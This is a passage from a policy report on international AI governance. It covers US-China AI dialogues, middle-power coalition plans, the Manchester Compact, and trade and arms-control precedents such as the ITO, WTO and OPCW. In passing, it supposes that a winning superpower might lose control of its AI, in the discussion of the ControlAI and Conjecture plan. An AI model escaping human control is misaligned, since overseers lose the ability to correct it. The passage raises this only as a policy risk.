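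The first written results came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, when the two governments issued separate but nearly identical statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due in November or earlier, and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

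The two governments' statements use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore doesn't show that the governments share MIRI's worry about machines that outthink people.

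The incident channel is still mostly a promise. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A warning could be very useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers, because China might otherwise mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

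On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in setting up the channel, described a wider purpose for it. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi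 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Discussion of safeguards | Nothing signed |
| Trade talks in the United States, September | First AI dialogue | Announcement by China's Commerce Ministry |
| Washington, September | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Separate written statements with nearly the same wording |
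| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | Reported agreement without published details |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account |

MIRI also describes a hypothetical six-stage route to its draft treaty, which gives a rough measure of progress. The first stage includes a joint declaration in which the U.S. and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. In the second, the two governments set up secure channels, tell each other about their most dangerous systems once a year and give notice of large training runs. So far, the United States and China have agreed on a channel but have announced no such declaration, disclosures or notice. An organization with its own staff appears only in the fourth stage, after the two countries have negotiated limits and tested ways to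 verify them.

Competition over chips makes the later stages harder. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute remained unresolved afterward. China would have an obvious reason to distrust a limit on training proposed by a government that was also trying to limit its access to chips.

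### Pressure inside the United States

The United States could make a deal with China alone without contradicting its refusal of international control, and Trump has already gone further with Xi than with the UN. But at the time of the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Bessent sounded more flexible in November, saying that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as AI advanced.

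Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from the AI companies. Amodei called for a slowdown less than two weeks before the September summit, and Altman and Musk supported him. Each company fears losing its place if it slows alone, which gives these executives a practical reason to want governments involved. Musk has suggested that he joined the race because it would go on without him. A pact among American companies would remove their fear of one another but not of Chinese competitors, so an executive who sincerely wants a slowdown should also want an agreement with China. But an executive who wants to avoid a slowdown can cite China as the reason it is impossible.

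The incident channel followed weeks of such calls, but this is weak evidence that the calls produced it. The channel places almost no burden on the companies, and Trump did not adopt the slowdown they had asked for.

Members of Congress have also proposed measures that an agreement would need. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before release. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers, and MIRI's drafters adapted their definition of AI from it. Neither bill calls for talks with China, but a government that could already test models and protect whistleblowers would have less to build before it could comply with an international agreement.

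A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests two years later, although an American president had been the first leader to sign it. A president could avoid the Senate with a less formal deal, as with the Paris climate agreement, but a successor could then drop it. That risk would give China a good reason to give up little in return.

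These signs make a modest agreement between the two governments more likely than it seemed a year ago. They are much weaker evidence that a central body is likely, because the American officials and executives involved can all get what they are asking for without accepting an international secretariat.

### What other countries would get

Joint sponsorship might therefore produce a pact between the two governments instead of a central body. The dialogue and the incident channel would earn at most one of five points on Guey and colleagues' scale, for having a defined membership. The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 was useful for decades but never grew into an organization. If the channel works well, the two governments may see even less reason to share information with anyone else.

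MIRI's draft would create a real organization, but members outside its Council would have little control over it. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, and all could attend a review conference every three years. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore. The Council's amendments would take effect for every member once the Council's members agreed. Under the NPT, an amendment needs a majority of all members and binds only the countries that ratify it.

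The rule on training runs would be especially hard for other countries to accept. If the French company Mistral wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, it would need written approval from inspectors from both the United States and China, where its main competitors are based. This is one reason middle powers might prefer a body of their own.

The draft compares its Council to the IAEA's board. But that board has 35 members, 22 of them elected by the agency's full membership, and none has a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this because the agency's main work was to inspect other countries. Washington and Beijing could conceivably divide AI inspections in a similar way, checking each other directly while a central body inspected everyone else. They would find such a body easier to sponsor than the one in the draft. The division made sense for nuclear weapons because the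 agency's job was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. But an AI inspectorate on the same plan would spend its time in countries that build almost none of the most capable models.

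## The case for a coalition of middle powers

Under joint sponsorship, the United States and China would run a central AI body, and other countries would join on terms set by those two. Some politicians and researchers would instead have middle powers found a body and the great powers join later. They disagree about how to get the great powers to join. Some hope that rules many countries already follow will attract them, while others would use trade restrictions to force them. A more expensive idea is for middle powers to build advanced AI together, which would give the United States and China a reason to bargain with them.

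### A different coalition for each issue

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known appeal to middle powers in Davos in January 2026. He said that great powers have turned tariffs, finance and supply chains into weapons (transcript in World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026*, 2026). He argued that a middle power negotiates from weakness when it deals with a hegemon alone, and that middle powers end up competing to be the most accommodating. In his view, they would do better to share the cost of protecting themselves than to build a "fortress" each.

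Carney's method is "variable geometry", or forming a different coalition for each issue. Canada was already in one for Ukraine and wanted to link the EU with the Trans-Pacific trade group in a bloc of 1.5 billion people. He mentioned AI in only one sentence, saying Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the companies with the largest data centers).

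This argument supports cooperation without a great power, but not necessarily a central body. Carney hoped for "a dense web of connections", and AI governance already has one. Governments that pick new partners for every issue have little reason to hand several functions to one organization. Carney also acknowledged that American hegemony had helped provide public goods such as open sea lanes and a stable financial system. A hegemonic stability theorist would agree and ask who will pay for these goods now.

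William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, doubted there would be enough money, because the United States owed the UN more than $4 billion and European governments were shifting their spending to defense (Hague, 2026, *The Future of Multilateralism*). He therefore wanted middle powers to reform existing institutions and form small groups chosen for what their members can do. Nine countries, for example, have about two-thirds of the world's thousand or so DNA-synthesis companies, so an agreement among them could make it much harder for terrorists to order dangerous DNA. The United States and China launched 90% of the objects sent into space in 2025, so they could prevent most new space debris.

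The same rule applied to frontier AI selects the United States and China and almost nobody else, which is the case for joint sponsorship. Hague did not go that far, because he thought an AI treaty would be virtually impossible to enforce. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads, but he saw no way to find out whether a government was running a forbidden AI program. His view seems too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which need many chips, but more convincing about small military systems. He preferred shared norms of responsible behavior, which a body of middle powers could write without inspecting anyone.

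In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had just shown that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted to learn from the institute's work. Kendall promised to publish advice in July on how to evaluate models.

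However, the institute's knowledge depends on American companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make them share a model. Its access to models before release has also come under threat. Ten other countries have similar institutes. If they pooled their staff, they could spread what Britain learns and repeat its tests, but they would still need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

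Cooperation increased in the autumn. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought like-minded ministers together on September 18. Three days later, more than 20 leaders issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the United States and China declined to support. The leaders asked for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Of these initiatives, the Call comes closest to proposing a central body, but most of what it asks for would require the participation of the frontier AI states.

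Carney signed the Call, and in October Britain and Canada renewed a separate agreement. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes joint work on standards, exchanges of information and possibly coordinated evaluations. The two governments don't need an American sponsor for this work, but they will send some sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States.

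Flexible coalitions can disappear without achieving much. France and Germany launched the Alliance for Multilateralism in September 2019, with Canada, Mexico, Chile, Singapore and Ghana, while the first Trump administration was abandoning international agreements. The alliance was an informal network with no secretariat, budget or fixed membership, and countries supported whichever of its projects they liked. On autonomous weapons, it endorsed principles that governments had already agreed in UN talks. After President Biden took the United States back into the Paris climate agreement in 2021, the members had less reason to organize without Washington. The alliance has left little trace and would have scored zero on Guey and colleagues' five-point scale.

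Carney's version also disappointed early. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that a gap between his rhetoric and coordination appeared within weeks, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting NATO allies. Failing to coordinate over a war is only weak evidence about coordination on AI, where the work is slower and more technical. But a coalition will probably do little in either case if it meets only when its members feel like it.

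### Forcing the great powers to accept limits

In late 2025 the London campaign group ControlAI and the AI safety company Conjecture published a much more confrontational plan, in which middle powers would form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The plan does not assume that either great power would cooperate at first.

The plan follows from a forecast in an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of the superpowers' economies. A middle power could ally itself with one superpower and hope to keep its sovereignty after that superpower wins, a strategy the planners call the "Vassal's Wager". They consider it a poor bet because the winner might lose control of its AI, and its allies could do nothing about that. They conclude that middle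 powers should act together while they still have some leverage.

| Step | What members would do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Founding agreement | Sign a binding treaty that takes effect once members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Show commitment before anyone pays a high price |
| Trade measures | Restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them | Make it costly to stay out |
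| Deterrence | Move from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation | Punish increasingly dangerous research |
| Self-defense | Treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack | Justify force as a last resort |

Members would agree on the red lines in advance and respond to each violation together, which would make it harder for a great power to retaliate against just one of them. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. The planners hope that a superpower would eventually join to isolate its rival, and that the rival would then have to follow. Like MIRI's draft treaty, the plan would end with inspections of everyone, but the middle powers would start it.

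A coalition could meet the founding threshold without a great power, but rich countries could not meet it alone. The EU, the UK, Japan and Canada produce about a quarter of the world's output but have only about 8% of its people. To reach 20% of the world's population, they would need India, or four or five other very populous countries. India is in the US-led Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil are in the China-led WAICO. The founders would have to recruit governments that the United States and China are already courting.

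Those governments would also give up a lot from the start. With both great powers outside, members would be restricting their own access to the AI services their companies and citizens use most. The United States could offer one member chips or a trade deal to leave, and each departure would leave the remaining members worse off. The treaty could impose heavy penalties for leaving, but these would make governments more reluctant to sign.

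In January 2026 Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, called the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and thought countries with such different politics could not be persuaded to adopt it. He praised its honesty about what it would take for other countries to stop the great powers. The planners concede that timing is critical. A superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept total economic isolation for a chance at winning everything. Force would then be the coalition's only remaining option, and few middle powers could credibly threaten the United States or China with it.

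### Building advanced AI together

Hague also suggested in his speech that a group of middle powers jointly back an open-source AI company, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, as a hedge against American and Chinese dominance. He had modest aims for it and called complete technological independence a fantasy.

President Emmanuel Macron of France was more ambitious at the UN in September. He said every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies.

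If a coalition's joint program reached the frontier, its members could inspect a leading developer on their own territory and learn about new capabilities at first hand. They could also offer to limit their program if the United States and China limited theirs. Middle powers currently have no comparable concession to offer.

But middle powers would start far behind. About 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, and American companies own some of that. Forethought, a research group, advises them against trying because it thinks catching up would be very hard. It would rather they secure access to American models and build the factories, robots and chips that powerful AI will need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* treats staying out of the race as an advantage because it lets middle powers concentrate on using AI.

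Countries can specialize instead. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) gives the example of Vietnam, which wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. Such a specialty could give a country some bargaining power, but a central body would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

A new frontier developer would also add a competitor to the race that a central body might want to slow down. Leicht complains that many safety advocates have been reluctant to support European computing projects for this reason. Their worry is reasonable if the coalition aims to limit dangerous development, because governments that had spent heavily on a program might not want to limit it. The worry matters less if the coalition only aims to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

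Even if the coalition succeeded, it would be little evidence that middle powers can found a body without a great power as sponsor. With a frontier developer and the European market, the coalition would itself be a great power by almost any definition, so the middle powers would have created a new sponsor of that kind.

### Leicht's case for national interests

Leicht addressed his essay to AI safety advocates, but most of it also applies to governments. He thinks middle powers should stop trying to govern how others develop AI and should instead prepare to adapt to its effects.

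Leicht starts from the claim that middle powers cannot change what frontier developers do. European rules formally cover the sale of AI in Europe, but they matter only if they change how American companies build their models. The EU has delayed enforcement of its AI Act several times, and he expects companies to appeal to the US government whenever a rule becomes a real burden. He thinks the UN has no power over an issue if a major power objects.

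This argument mostly supports the effectiveness claim, and middle powers could still found a body for training or scientific assessment. Leicht also makes an exception for the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He calls it a very effective tool, though he doubts that it achieves much more than SB-53, a California law that requires transparency from frontier developers.

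Leicht also argues that outside influence will keep weakening. Foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can build a system of compliance before opponents organize, as happened with the EU's privacy law. Leaders everywhere now care about AI, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on its technology companies. Leicht expects even a Democratic president to resist such rules, so a coalition could not simply wait for the next American election.

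However, public attention can also strengthen a government that wants rules. In November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's welfare department, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had probably made it possible. He has since promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. Leicht's essay said that nobody had got very far in persuading smaller governments to make the risk of human extinction their main national priority. It still isn't for Britain, but the prime minister now talks publicly about losing control of AI. This has done him little harm so far, because he has not forced any developer to do anything.

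Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) partly agrees with Leicht. It calls global coordination close to impossible under present conditions and advises governments and companies to prepare for a crisis that might change those conditions. Middle powers could do some of this preparation together. If they had already drafted a charter and hired a small staff, they could set up a body within weeks of a serious accident.

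Leicht also objects that trying to constrain American developers from abroad does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports and makes Washington more hostile to any treaty. It also uses middle powers' scarce leverage on a benefit for the whole world, which makes safety advocates look indifferent to their own countries. The objection is strong against the ControlAI and Conjecture plan, which openly threatens an ally, but it hardly applies to the agreement between Britain and Canada, which threatens nobody and helps both countries protect themselves. The Trump administration also has its own reasons for refusing international control, so more tactful allies might not have changed its mind.

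Leicht also argues that safety organizations could put their limited staff, money and credibility to better use on other risks. Criminals could use AI against rich countries with poorly prepared governments. Automation could move income from a middle power's workers to American companies that its government cannot easily tax. Frightened governments might start conflicts or try to halt AI development by cutting off chip supplies, which he thinks would be economically suicidal.

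A small advocacy group may have to choose between this work and global governance, but a government can do both. Britain's latest budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defense and protecting public services. The tests serve British interests, and sharing the results costs little more. Countries could pursue several of Leicht's own priorities more cheaply together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier cyber crises. A central body for defense against misuse would fit Leicht's advice quite well, although he does not propose one.

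Leicht allows that middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became strong by pursuing their own interests. The ControlAI and Conjecture planners would reply that there may not be time, because they expect those countries to get weaker as AI improves. The concentration of computing power supports their forecast. But Leicht is probably right that most governments would not dare to use their current leverage as the planners want.

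### Who would lead the coalition

The UK is the most active candidate. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do so. The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* argues that those two countries should lead together.

On November 30, Burnham said he wanted the G20, the main forum of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

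- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

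Britain is not really following the coalition-first approach, though, because it is working through the G20, which includes both great powers and operates by consensus. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. But his first UN speech also brought a British-American partnership on AI and defense, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). An American ally can still mediate, but China has some reason to doubt its neutrality.

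The project also faces difficulties at home. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, calls Burnham's project a "coalition of the willing" and lists pressure from technology companies and a tight schedule as further obstacles. If the United States blocked the compact, Burnham could take it outside the G20 and sign it with whoever was willing. A compact signed that way would test the coalition view much better than a text weak enough for everyone to accept.

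Other middle powers might not want to follow Britain. In November, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden agreed to set up an international AI defense center to share good practice and anticipate advances, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). France also wants to have its own frontier models, while Britain has concentrated on testing models built by others. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Brookings argues that middle powers end up in American-led frameworks by default when they have not built their own, and competition among possible leaders makes that more likely.

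A middle power leading the coalition could be a sponsor, since Britain or France could do all four of a sponsor's jobs. Most defenders of a coalition can therefore accept that a body needs a sponsor, as long as the sponsor doesn't have to be a great power.

Britain does not yet qualify as a sponsor, because it has proposed a compact and is recruiting support for it but has not proposed a permanent organization or offered to fund one. Britain would give something up by accepting rules, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British law could bind the work done there, although DeepMind's American owner could move some of it abroad.

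A leader of this size could make a coalition easier to form but could not fund the body alone. If one of the six middle powers in the earlier example paid 25, the full amount the body was worth to it, the other five would still have to pay 15 each, instead of about 16.7. The leader would have no net gain from the body itself, so it would need some other reward, such as prestige or the headquarters.

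Leadership through the G20 is also temporary. According to Barker (2026), *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027, and South Korea is due to take over the presidency the following year. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so unless the compact had its own staff and budget, its survival would depend on how much the South Korean government cared about a British project.

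## Past organizations whose founding turned on American support

Britain wants American consent to its AI compact, but it could in principle leave the United States out and sign with other countries. The founders of several earlier organizations faced much the same choice. In trade, the United States abandoned an organization it had proposed and later joined one it had opposed. American decisions partly explain why an inspectorate exists for chemical weapons but not for biological weapons. In aviation, the United States founded a body that worked for more than twenty years without the Soviet Union.

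### A trade organization that Congress never approved

American officials began planning the International Trade Organization (ITO) in 1943. According to *The United States, the ITO, and the WTO* (Eichengreen and Odell, 1996), these officials wanted countries to treat all trading partners equally, negotiate lower trade barriers and give up import quotas except in unusual circumstances. Other governments were less keen. Britain wanted to protect its trade with the Commonwealth, and many poorer countries wanted quotas to shelter new industries. But Britain needed an American loan in 1945, and it had to commit to nondiscriminatory trade to get one.

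Representatives of more than 50 countries signed the organization's charter in Havana in March 1948. The United States had made large concessions to reach agreement. Countries could still use quotas when they ran short of foreign currency or, with prior approval, to develop an industry. Each member would have one vote, although the United States would have a permanent seat on the 18-member executive board.

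These concessions lost the charter much of its support at home. Protectionists would have opposed it anyway, but several large business groups that favored freer trade also turned against it because they expected the United States to keep its promises while other countries used the loopholes. Business lobbyists had also insisted, against the State Department's advice, that the charter protect foreign investments, but other governments weakened the clause so much that investors thought they would be better off without it.

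President Truman did not send the charter to Congress until April 1949. In his message, Truman (1949) called membership "an essential forward step" in foreign policy, but he used most of his influence with Congress on the Marshall Plan and the North Atlantic Treaty. Then the Korean War began. On November 21, 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the cabinet that the bill had made no progress and proposed dropping it. Several colleagues agreed, according to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950). Congress never voted on the charter.

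The other signatories could have founded the organization without the United States, because once a year had passed the charter required only twenty acceptances from any of them. But only Liberia accepted without conditions, and Australia made its acceptance depend on the United States and Britain. In February 1951 Britain announced that it would not ratify. A New Zealand newspaper thought this unsurprising, because without its prime mover and most generous contributor the organization "could have no real meaning" (The Press' *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951)).

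The ITO is good evidence for the founding claim, but the existence of an alternative agreement complicates it. While the ITO talks continued, a smaller group of countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which took effect in January 1948. Truman could join GATT under powers Congress had already given him. The United States and its main trading partners therefore had most of the tariff cuts they wanted without the ITO. Eichengreen and Odell call this an exit option, meaning a country's best alternative to an agreement. They suggest that the ITO might have fared better if other governments had made GATT conditional on it.

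The ITO's failure also fits poorly with hegemonic stability theory. Eichengreen and Odell point out that the United States dominated world trade far more in the late 1940s than in 1994, so the theory predicts that it would accept the ITO more readily than the World Trade Organization. Instead, it rejected the ITO and accepted the World Trade Organization. The State Department kept Congress largely in the dark about the ITO until 1946, and by the time it started asking for support, the public was losing interest in new international organizations. A president's enthusiasm for a central AI body would likewise fall far short of American sponsorship.

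GATT was supposed to be temporary, but it gradually acquired a secretariat, committees and a habit of deciding by consensus. In 1955 its members considered making it a formal organization. According to *The Road from GATT to MTO* (Patterson and Patterson, 1994), that attempt also failed for lack of American support, although the other members apparently did not feel strongly about it. For more than four decades, governments governed most world trade under an agreement that was not officially an organization. An AI forum could grow the same way, without anyone founding a central body.

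### A trade organization that Washington opposed

By 1990 members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had added separate agreements on matters such as subsidies and product standards, each with its own signatories and often its own procedure for disputes. In April 1990 Canada's trade minister, John Crosbie, proposed a World Trade Organization (WTO) to bring them together. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, made a similar proposal that spring, drawing heavily on a study by the legal scholar John Jackson. The United States responded in October by proposing a GATT management board, which could then design a successor.

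In December 1991 GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, still included the proposal for a new organization in a 436-page draft covering everything the governments had been negotiating since 1986. The United States was the only country in the talks that strongly opposed the organization, and it wanted the others to drop the proposal.

The American objections were mostly about voting. Under Dunkel's draft, a majority of members could decide what the agreements meant, and an amendment would bind every member once two-thirds had accepted it. A group of small countries could therefore, in theory, have changed the obligations of the United States. American negotiators first suggested weighting the votes so that the United States could never lose, which developing countries strongly opposed. The Americans then proposed a body with a similar structure but no independent legal standing, which would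 decide most things by consensus. Patterson and Patterson found that no other delegation had supported this proposal by the winter of 1993.

The United States gave way on the morning of December 15, 1993, the last day of the talks. By then it had won most of the argument about voting. The final agreement kept GATT's practice of consensus, and amendments that change members' rights generally bind only the members that accept them. The Geneva news service SUNS (1993) reported that negotiators also changed the body's name from the Multilateral Trade Organization, used in the draft, to the World Trade Organization because the United States preferred it.

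Canada and the Community kept a proposal alive for more than three years against American opposition, in a forum where the United States could have blocked it. Canada and France failed to do this with their AI panel in 2019. The proposal most likely survived because the United States badly wanted the rules the new organization would administer. American companies wanted protection for patents and copyrights abroad and access to foreign markets in services, and GATT covered neither. GATT also could not stop countries from signing only the agreements they liked. The United States had been able to do without the ITO because it could fall back on GATT, but GATT was no longer good enough, and regional deals such as the one with Canada and Mexico covered too little American trade to replace it.

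Congress still took some persuading. Since 1974 American law had required trade negotiators to consult industry and congressional committees throughout negotiations, so there were fewer surprises than in 1948. President Clinton also won support by granting favors to industries including steel, lumber and apparel. Senator Bob Dole withheld his support until he was promised a panel of American judges to review WTO rulings against the United States. The House then approved the agreement by 288 votes to 146 and the Senate by 76 to 24.

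The current US administration has no comparable list of AI rules that it wants other countries to accept. The closest equivalent is probably protecting AI technology from theft and leaks, which the administration is pursuing through Pax Silica. That grouping serves as an exit option, much as GATT did in 1950. To repeat Canada's success, a middle power would need to find something that the United States wants from other governments and cannot get through a supply-chain grouping.

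### How two members emptied the old agreement

The United States and the Community disagreed about the organization, but they agreed that every country should have to accept the whole package. GATT's most-favored-nation clause made this difficult because it required each member to give every other member its best tariff terms. A country could therefore refuse the new rules on patents and still benefit from the new tariff cuts.

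Amending GATT would not have solved the problem. An amendment needed the approval of two-thirds of the members and bound only those that accepted it, and changing the most-favored-nation clause needed everyone's consent. Nor did GATT have a procedure for winding itself up. But any member could leave, as Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, reported from Geneva. The United States and the Community used this right in five steps:

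1. They gathered nearly all the results of the negotiations into one agreement, which a government had to accept or reject as a whole. Only four minor agreements, on subjects such as civil aircraft and beef, remained optional.
2. They included in the package a new version of GATT that was legally separate from the original of 1947. Countries that joined the WTO would owe their tariff promises to each other under the new version.
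3. They joined the WTO themselves.
4. They withdrew from the original GATT, which ended their obligations to any country that had stayed outside the WTO.
5. A country that refused the package could then keep its membership in the old GATT, but it would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

Rich countries had usually obtained concessions from poor ones by opening their own markets further. In 1992, the legal scholar Robert Hudec correctly predicted that this time they would obtain concessions from poor countries "simply by agreeing not to destroy the market access they already have".

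The threat was public early on. In October 1990 the United States circulated a paper proposing a successor to GATT, and the Community circulated one of its own. The Community thought leaving GATT then would distract from the talks, but it suggested returning to the idea if too few countries accepted the results, and it openly described withdrawal as possible "leverage". Raghavan complained that many developing countries had kept a low profile in the negotiations on new subjects or stayed out of them, partly to avoid antagonizing the major industrial countries. Some of their diplomats said privately that they would not sign the results, but a single package would remove that choice.

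Historians disagree about the origin of the WTO's all-or-nothing rule. *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (Wolfe, 2008) lists three accounts. In the first, rich countries wrote the rule into the launch of the talks in 1986 to get around Brazil and India, which wanted to keep services separate. In the second, American negotiators adopted it in 1990 to prevent the free riding that had followed the previous round. In the third, it became important only in 1991, when a common procedure for disputes seemed to require a common organization.

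*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) treats the episode as typical of GATT and the WTO. Their members formally decide by consensus, as equals. But Steinberg found that trade rounds have ended in power-based bargaining, in which states use pressure from outside the rules and may leave some members worse off. He called consensus under these conditions "organized hypocrisy".

Pressure explains only part of why countries joined. The package also promised to phase out rich countries' quotas on textiles and clothing, a change many developing countries badly wanted. Wolfe argues that members value the trading system more than any single bargain within it. These motives are hard to separate, because a government that joined for the textile deal also avoided losing access to American and European customers.

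The WTO gained members quickly. The United States, Canada and the EU handed in their ratifications in the last days of 1994, and about 85 countries had signed up by then, according to The Moscow Times' *WTO a Go as Founders Turn in Ratification*. Nearly all the remaining members of GATT joined within about two years.

Neither the United States nor the EU could have done this so easily alone. If the United States alone had left GATT, a country that refused the package would still have had guaranteed access to European customers. The method also depended on having existing rights to withdraw. No AI agreement gives countries a right to foreign chips or models, so no sponsor could threaten to end such a right. But the United States already decides who may buy the best chips, and it could offer more reliable access to members of a body it supported. The EU could offer or restrict access to its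 customers, as it did in 1994.

### Inspectors for chemical weapons but not biological ones

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 began as a joint project of the two superpowers. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and President Nixon renounced the weapons the following year. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The treaty bans the weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where both sponsors had a veto. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons program after signing.

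A treaty banning chemical weapons took another twenty years. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft in Geneva that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union rejected this at first but accepted mandatory inspections on request in August 1987. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The following year the United States gave up its demand to keep a small stockpile until every country capable of making the weapons had joined. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and more than 120 countries signed it in January 1993.

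The convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors in The Hague have verified the destruction of all the stocks that members declared, including the last American ones in 2023. The OPCW is a central body with far-reaching functions, and it constrained the great powers as well as other countries.

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect. The treaty was due to start 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, whichever countries those were. Hungary became the 65th on October 31, 1996, which set the starting date at April 29, 1997. Without ratification, the United States would have had no seat on the OPCW's governing council and no Americans among its inspectors. Members would also have had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and American chemical companies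 warned of lost sales.

Other governments had much more leverage over the founding of the OPCW than over that of the ITO, because they had shown that they would start without the United States. But they did not found the OPCW against American wishes, since presidents from both parties had supported the treaty and American negotiators had written much of it. The deadline helped to overcome opposition in the Senate, which is a smaller achievement than changing a president's mind.

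Consent also came with conditions. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Other members could cite these exceptions to justify their own.

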